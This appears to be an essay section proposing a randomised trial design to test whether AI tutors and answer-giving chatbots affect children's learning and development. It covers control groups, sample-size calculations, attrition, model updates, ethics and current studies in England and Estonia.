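Suppose researchers recruit classes of eight- and nine-year-olds learning multiplication and fractions, and classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds learning to solve equations. They randomly assign each class to one of four groups for a school year. One group has only its usual mathematics lessons. The other three also practise for half an hour three times a week on a website that sets everyone the same problems and marks each answer right or wrong. One of these three has no AI, one has a chatbot that gives answers on request, and one has a guided tutor that runs on the same AI model but gives only hints and feedback.

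Each comparison between two conditions answers a different question.

| Comparison | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI and usual teaching | 90 minutes of practice a week | What does extra practice do by itself? |
| Guided tutor and practice without AI | Hints and feedback from AI | Does the tutor add anything to the same practice? |
| Chatbot and practice without AI | Answers on request | Do pupils learn less when they can get the answers? |
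| Guided tutor and chatbot | Whether the AI gives the solution | Does the design matter if the model is the same? |
| Guided tutor and usual teaching | Practice and AI together | What would a school gain from the whole package? |

Researchers often leave out the classes that practise without AI. StudentBench, the trial of AI tutors with adults, had no such group, so its gain of about 6 percentage points after an hour of tutoring is hard to interpret. If an hour of practice alone would have added 5 points, the tutor added only about one. If practice alone would have added 8, the tutor reduced the gain by about 2. The trial's results can't distinguish between these cases, as Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge. In the mathematics sessions, people who solved more practice problems correctly also gained more, which is consistent with practice causing much of the gain.

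*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. It studied Medly, an AI tutor that sets and marks science exam questions, with English pupils aged about 13 to 15. Half the pupils used Medly for about 30 minutes a week, and the others spent the same time revising the same topic in any other way they liked. After four weeks, the Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But Medly had pupils write answers to exam questions, while pupils revising on their own may have reread their notes. The gain could have come from practising exam questions, which pupils could also have done with a worksheet.

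To avoid this problem, all the practising classes need the same problems and the same practice time. The number of problems that pupils finish can vary, because if an AI tutor's explanations slow pupils down, that should count in its result. The website also has to mark answers for every practising class, since immediate marking probably helps pupils even without AI.

### Who does the thinking

Some pupils given a guided tutor will click through its hints without thinking for themselves, and some given an answer-giving chatbot will use it only to check their own work. Fan therefore separates the kind of help that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that each pupil does. Fan divides this thinking into planning, producing an answer, monitoring progress, checking and correcting. A pupil who works out an equation and asks the chatbot whether it is right has planned and produced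 the answer but left the checking to the chatbot.

Chat logs can show this, but software that sorts thousands of conversations makes mistakes, so people have to check a sample. Fan learned this from a pilot study that sorted descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they required. Two people who read 100 descriptions agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A shortcut based only on the first verb agreed with them much less (0.49). The software should also find differences between pupils in the same class. If it labels every pupil who has the chatbot as copying, it may only be detecting which program they have.

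The main comparison should still be between the classes as the researchers assigned them, because pupils choose how to use a tool. The logs can help explain a difference between the classes, but researchers can attribute that difference to the tool only because they assigned the classes at random.

Fan would also split the guided tutor into three versions. One would give hints, one would give feedback on the pupil's attempt, and one would evaluate the attempt, which could include having the pupil teach or correct the AI. This would show which kind of help works, but each added version needs as many classes as the others.

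### What to measure

The most important outcome is pupils' score on a mathematics test taken without any tools. Pupils should take the test before the trial, at the end of the first year, about four months later, and at the end of the second year. Comparing the second and third tests shows how much pupils forget over the summer. Marks during practice measure assisted performance, and researchers need them mainly to see how far it differs from unassisted skill.

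Some test questions should differ from those on the practice website. If pupils practised solving 3x + 5 = 20, a word problem they must turn into an equation would test near transfer. To test far transfer, pupils could do tasks that none of the practice tools would have done for them, such as finding the flaw in a short argument about history or completing the patterns in Raven's matrices.

The general claim also concerns self-control, so the trial needs both tests of working memory, inhibition and switching and teachers' ratings, since test scores and ratings agree only weakly. A planning task should require pupils to decide what to work on and in what order, because a guided tutor may give them little practice at this. To test persistence, researchers could time how long pupils keep trying a hard but solvable puzzle, with a small prize for solving it, because the adults in the experiments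 on giving up had nothing to gain by continuing.

People who do not know which tool a class used should give and mark the tests, because a teacher who knows which pupils had the tutor can favour them without meaning to. In the Medly trial, AI marked the answers, but class teachers then checked the marking and could change it. Computers can cut the cost of marking thousands of scripts. According to research that Fan cites, AI can score written answers reliably enough with a test of only 14 questions.

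### How many classes it takes

The trial should be large enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD. This is about half the loss in the Turkish trial and equals the gain that American pupils still had a year after using ASSISTments. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, because effects in ordinary use are likely to be smaller than in tightly controlled experiments.

Researchers usually call an estimated difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would fail to detect it. To be detected in 80% of trials, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

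With n pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting 2.8 × √(2/n) equal to 0.10 gives n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.10)², or about 1,570 pupils in each group.

This assumes that researchers assign pupils individually. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and often have similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 pupils from different schools. If researchers assign whole classes of 25 and 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, they have to multiply the number of pupils by 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, where 24 is the number of classmates each pupil has. That makes about 7,200 pupils, or 289 classes, in each group. Even with hundreds of pupils in each class, the trial would need at least 236 classes per group.

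Earlier test scores help much more. If they explain half the variation in later scores, both between and within classes, the trial needs half as many classes.

| Smallest difference to detect | Pupils per group, assigned singly | Classes per group | Classes per group, using earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 289 | 145 |
| 0.20 SD | 393 | 73 | 37 |

Four groups of 145 classes make 580 classes and 14,500 pupils. If each school supplied four classes, the trial would need 145 schools, about as many as took part in the largest trial of Cognitive Tutor. Testing several main comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction for three comparisons would increase the classes needed per group from 145 to about 193.

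These figures are for one age group. If researchers split the 145 classes equally between younger and older pupils, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the two ages only if it was about 0.20 SD or larger. Almost all the evidence on AI comes from teenagers and adults, so it would be better to recruit 145 classes of eight- and nine-year-olds per group and study older pupils in a second trial.

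Comparing a tool's effects on pupils with strong and weak prior skills requires fewer classes, since both groups sit in the same classes and the differences between classes largely cancel out. This comparison is worth planning because reading answers off a calculator held back mainly the third-graders who knew few multiplication facts. Researchers should register it before the trial begins, because anyone who divides pupils in enough ways afterwards will find some group that the tool seems to have harmed.

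### A delay or a lasting shortfall

A gap at the end of the first year would show that pupils with the chatbot had learned less, but not that the chatbot had harmed their development. To test for that, the researchers give every class the same conditions in the second year, then compare the classes again. The table shows, with invented numbers, three things that could happen to the gap between the chatbot classes and those that practised without AI.

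| Pattern | Gap after year 1 | Gap after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | −0.20 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Lasting shortfall | −0.20 SD | −0.20 SD |
| Growing shortfall | −0.20 SD | −0.35 SD |

In the first case, the chatbot pupils catch up, perhaps because the next year's lessons revise what they missed. In the second case, they learn as much as the others the next year but never make up the loss. In the third case, they learn less even with the same lessons and tools, which could happen if the new topics depend on the old ones or if pupils have got used to giving up quickly.

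No class should use the answer-giving chatbot in the second year. If it does harm, the classes that had practised without AI would get worse, and the gap would close because everyone had fallen behind. Giving every class the guided tutor avoids this and lets the classes that had usual teaching share any benefit. The second test also has to be hard enough, because if most pupils got nearly full marks, the gap would disappear whatever they had learned.

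With 145 classes per group, the 95% confidence interval for each gap would extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a loss larger than about 0.07 SD. Northcutt and colleagues used a much looser standard when they called AI and human tutoring equivalent, allowing a difference of up to 0.25 SD. By that standard, the loss in the Turkish classes could count as equivalent to no loss in a large enough trial.

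Two years is still a short part of childhood, and in the Mainz trial some gains from memory training appeared only later. Researchers could ask parents at the start for permission to look up their children's future exam results, which would cost much less than testing thousands of teenagers again.

### Chatbots at home and unused tools

Pupils in every group of a trial can use a chatbot at home. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report, cites a survey of 5,000 people aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, of whom 79% had used AI for homework or assignments. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' scores by 0.20 SD, and 90% of pupils in the chatbot classes and 40% in the classes without AI use one for their mathematics. The gap between the classes will be only 0.10 SD, and the trial will need four times as many classes to detect it as it would to detect a gap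 of 0.20 SD.

The practice should therefore take place in school, with an adult watching and other websites blocked. Researchers also need to ask pupils in all four groups how they use AI at home, in a questionnaire that teachers never see. Younger children probably use chatbots less on their own, which is another reason to start with them.

Classes may also share a tool with one another, especially if they have the same teacher. Assigning whole schools prevents this but requires more schools. Another EEF trial, on teachers' lesson planning, assigns whole college departments and gives the comparison group the materials afterwards. According to EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, each college also gets £100 if its teachers do not share the materials during the trial.

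People may also stop using the tool. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a ten-week trial with 464 teachers in 108 schools. About a fifth of those who got an AI lesson planner never used it, and use declined over the ten weeks. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. The result is useful to a head teacher deciding whether to recommend the planner, but less useful for estimating the effects of regular use. In a trial with pupils, timetabled sessions would prevent much of this non-use.

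### Pupils who drop out

Of the 929 pupils who began the Medly trial, 31% did not take the final test. The share was higher in the comparison group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). If the extra pupils missing from the comparison group were mostly weak, that group's average would be too high and the trial would understate Medly's benefit, while losing mostly strong pupils would have the opposite effect.

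Recruiting more pupils makes an estimate more precise but does not remove this bias, which arises when different kinds of pupil leave different groups. Losing a few pupils from every class reduces precision only slightly. If 4 of every 25 pupils left, the trial would need about 150 classes per group instead of 145. Researchers can reduce the bias by holding tests in ordinary lessons, returning to test absent pupils, and using national test results for children who change school. They should also calculate how the result would change if the missing pupils had done unusually badly or well.

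### Models that change midway

Most AI models will be replaced before a two-year trial ends. Northcutt and colleagues added new tutors to StudentBench as they came out, and defended testing people straight after the session partly by arguing that tutors go out of date before researchers can publish a long study. Harrison and colleagues call this problem the "moving intervention". They point out that software changes quickly, functions such as hints and marking change more slowly, and the educational aim behind them changes slowest.

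A trial of how AI tutors affect development should test a difference that will last through model updates, such as whether the AI gives pupils the solution. The chatbot that gives answers and the guided tutor that withholds them should always run on the same model, and researchers should update both on the same day and record the version. They could also put the same few hundred pupil questions to both programs every month to check that this difference remains.

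Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, already does something similar. It gives upper secondary pupils a ChatGPT-based app that asks questions before it helps. Staff continuously test the app against 19 criteria that educational psychologists drew up, such as whether it prompts pupils to notice their own mistakes, and adjust it when it doesn't meet them (Apolitical, a website for public servants).

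### Is it right to run the trial?

The hardest ethical question is whether researchers may have eight-year-olds use an answer-giving chatbot for a year when they suspect it will do harm. The argument for the trial is that many children already use chatbots without anyone measuring the effect, and a national policy based on a guess could harm far more children than a trial would. But researchers recruit the children in a trial, so they have a duty to limit any harm to them.

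Researchers could start with one topic for six weeks, then reteach it, and continue for a full year only if the loss is small. An independent panel could compare the groups each term and stop the chatbot condition if those classes fall clearly behind. If the panel still thinks the risk is too great for young children, researchers could leave that condition out and compare the guided tutor with practice alone. They could then study answer-giving chatbots among families whose children already use them, by randomly choosing half of the families and offering them help to cut down.

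Privacy needs equal care because chat logs contain children's mistakes and sometimes their troubles. Fan proposes that pupils should be able to refuse without academic penalty, and that researchers should control the records, not teachers who give grades or anyone who handles discipline. Researchers should delete records after a set time, never use them for decisions about individual pupils, and check whether the software misjudges pupils who have disabilities or speak several languages.

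Asking every parent to sign a consent form can bias the sample, because the families who return it may differ from those who do not. Harrison and colleagues relied on head teachers' consent, which is easier to justify for four weeks of routine revision than for a year of recorded conversations. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics analysed the risks of the national programme while it was still developing, and AI Leap published an overview of the findings.

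### Cheaper designs

Following 14,500 children for two years would be expensive, and several cheaper designs could answer parts of the question.

Fan proposes linking pupils' chat records, with their consent, to tests that the same pupils take without AI. Each test would cover topics the pupil had discussed with the chatbot, and include a delayed section and some unfamiliar problems. Pupils would use the AI in their ordinary coursework, so the study could show whether those who hand over more of the thinking later do worse, and whether the loss grows with use. Fan acknowledges that it could not show that AI caused any loss. An earlier attempt with existing data on 181 university students shows why the tests matter. The students did much better on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so Fan could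 not say how much of the gap came from AI.

In a randomised encouragement design, every child may use the tool, but researchers prompt a randomly chosen half to use it more. Suppose reminders raise the share of children using a guided tutor from 40% to 60%, and raise the average test score by 0.02 SD. Only a fifth of the children used the tutor because of the reminders, so the effect on them would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 SD. Researchers don't have to deny any child the tool, but they need 25 times as many pupils to detect a difference of 0.02 SD as to detect 0.10 SD. The estimate is also wrong if the reminders affect scores in other ways. For example, a parent who gets a weekly message about a tutor may start checking homework as well.

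Governments can learn from a staggered rollout if they introduce a tool to schools in random order and compare the schools that have it with those still waiting. *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, by Estonia's Ministry of Education and Research, describes a plan to start with pupils in Grades 10 and 11 and add vocational schools and the new Grade 10 a year later. That order makes comparisons difficult, because vocational pupils differ from the others in many ways. Drawing lots to decide when each school joined would have cost little more. Even a random rollout loses its comparison group once the last school joins, so it can show the effects of the first year or two but not much beyond.

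Teachers can also run small trials. The Medly study combined 39 of these, in which a website assigned pupils at random and analysed the results for the teacher. Harrison and colleagues treat the first trial of a tool as provisional. Other teachers then repeat it with different pupils and newer versions, and researchers combine the results. This is a good way to find out whether hints should come before or after a pupil's first attempt, but even fifty four-week trials cannot show what happens after a year. Teachers are also busy, and the survey on how pupils had used Medly came back from only six of the 39 trials, so the researchers know little about what happened in most classes.

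### Studies under way

On 27 November 2026, the EEF announced three randomised trials of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and other AI tools. It plans to run them in a total of up to 134 English secondary schools in spring and summer 2027 (EEF).

| Pupils | Comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Year 9 maths (aged 13–14), up to 51 schools | Gemini's guided mode for homework, or usual homework support | In class, after six weeks |
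| Year 10 science (aged 14–15), up to 63 schools | Guided AI, standard AI, or revision without AI | Without AI, one to two weeks after a revision session |
| Year 9 biology, up to 20 schools | Learning with or without AI tools | About three weeks later |

The Year 10 trial comes closest to the design set out above, because it compares guided and standard AI modes with revision that uses no AI. It could show whether the guided mode protects learning, but it covers only one revision session. The biology trial will also test how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. None of the three trials includes primary pupils or lasts long enough to show whether pupils who fall behind later catch up.

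In a more ambitious study in Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu are running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial combines pupils' chat logs with standardised tests, and also tracks persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI says the three partners have built a set of measures for following learning over time, which the trial will check. According to OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education*, the Tartu researchers are studying how AI affects cognition over time, which few other projects attempt.

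The timing and scale of the programme limit what the first results can show. Pupils got the app only in late January 2026, after parliament had changed the law. By March, about 7,700 of roughly 20,000 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of those 7,700 used the app each week. Nearly every upper secondary school joined in the first year, which leaves few schools without the app for comparison. Comparing different ways of using the app would be easier.

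Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but OpenAI's November report on its work with governments still included no measured effects on learning. It did include satisfaction ratings, with 182 respondents giving the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to PyTorchKR. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it supplies the technology and helps run the trial. In its report, OpenAI itself advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

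Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was "waiting for an impact study" before approaching primary schools (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). A study of sixteen-year-olds will not show whether the app is safe for eight-year-olds, so researchers will have to test younger children directly.

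In May 2027 the OECD will publish full results from a new part of PISA that tests how well 15-year-olds learn and solve problems with digital tools. The first figures show that almost two-thirds of pupils in OECD countries reached the expected level in computational problem solving, which includes breaking a complex problem into small steps. Only half reached that level and also had basic skills in science, reading and mathematics. The full results may show whether frequent chatbot users are worse at such problems than other pupils with similar marks. But PISA tests each pupil only once, so any gap could come from existing differences between pupils who choose to use chatbots often and those who don't.

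### Deciding in advance what would count

Researchers should publish their criteria for harm and benefit before they see any results. Otherwise, supporters and critics of AI could both claim that an ambiguous result supports them. In studies of chat records, Fan would see evidence of harm if pupils who leave most of the thinking to AI later remember less and cope worse with new problems. The loss should grow with use, remain after adjusting for which pupils choose to rely on AI, appear at other schools and match the results of a randomised experiment. The evidence would point to benefit if pupils who keep doing the thinking do at least as well as others without AI, and also save time.

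In the trial, researchers can apply a similar standard to each of the three claims about stunting. The table compares classes that had the answer-giving chatbot with classes that practised without AI. Students take all the tests without tools. The limit of 0.10 SD is a judgement about which losses are too small to matter.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
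| Pupils learn less of the skill they practise | A loss of at least 0.10 SD after year 1, with a confidence interval that excludes zero | An interval that rules out a loss of more than 0.10 SD |
| General reasoning or self-control develops less | A loss of that size on unpractised reasoning tasks, executive function or persistence | Intervals that rule out such a loss on all three |
| The shortfall lasts | A loss of that size after a year of equal conditions | An interval after year 2 that rules out such a loss |

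If the chatbot did no harm, a trial with 145 classes per group would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 0.10 SD on any one test. Finding no significant difference in a small trial is only weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless. Results that neither show harm nor rule out a loss of that size would be inconclusive, and researchers should say so.

The word "stunt" would be fair only if the results met the standard for support on both the lasting gap and general reasoning or self-control. If pupils lost ground in mathematics and then caught up, the chatbot would have wasted part of a year. If they scored above the classes with usual teaching but below those that practised alone, they would still have benefited from the extra practice, but less than they could have.

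The same rules apply to the guided tutor. If its classes matched those that practised without AI on every test, parents could stop worrying about harm from that kind of program over two years, though a school might question paying for one. If the tutor raised mathematics scores but lowered those on the planning task, schools would have to weigh the gain against the loss, or redesign the tutor so that pupils choose more of their own work.

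The answer may also differ by age. If an answer-giving chatbot left lasting gaps among eight-year-olds but not among thirteen-year-olds, the trial would support a ban in elementary schools, as in New York, but not a moratorium for pupils of all ages, as in Los Angeles. If the tutor did no harm at either age, New York's decision to include AI tutors in its ban would be hard to defend on developmental grounds.
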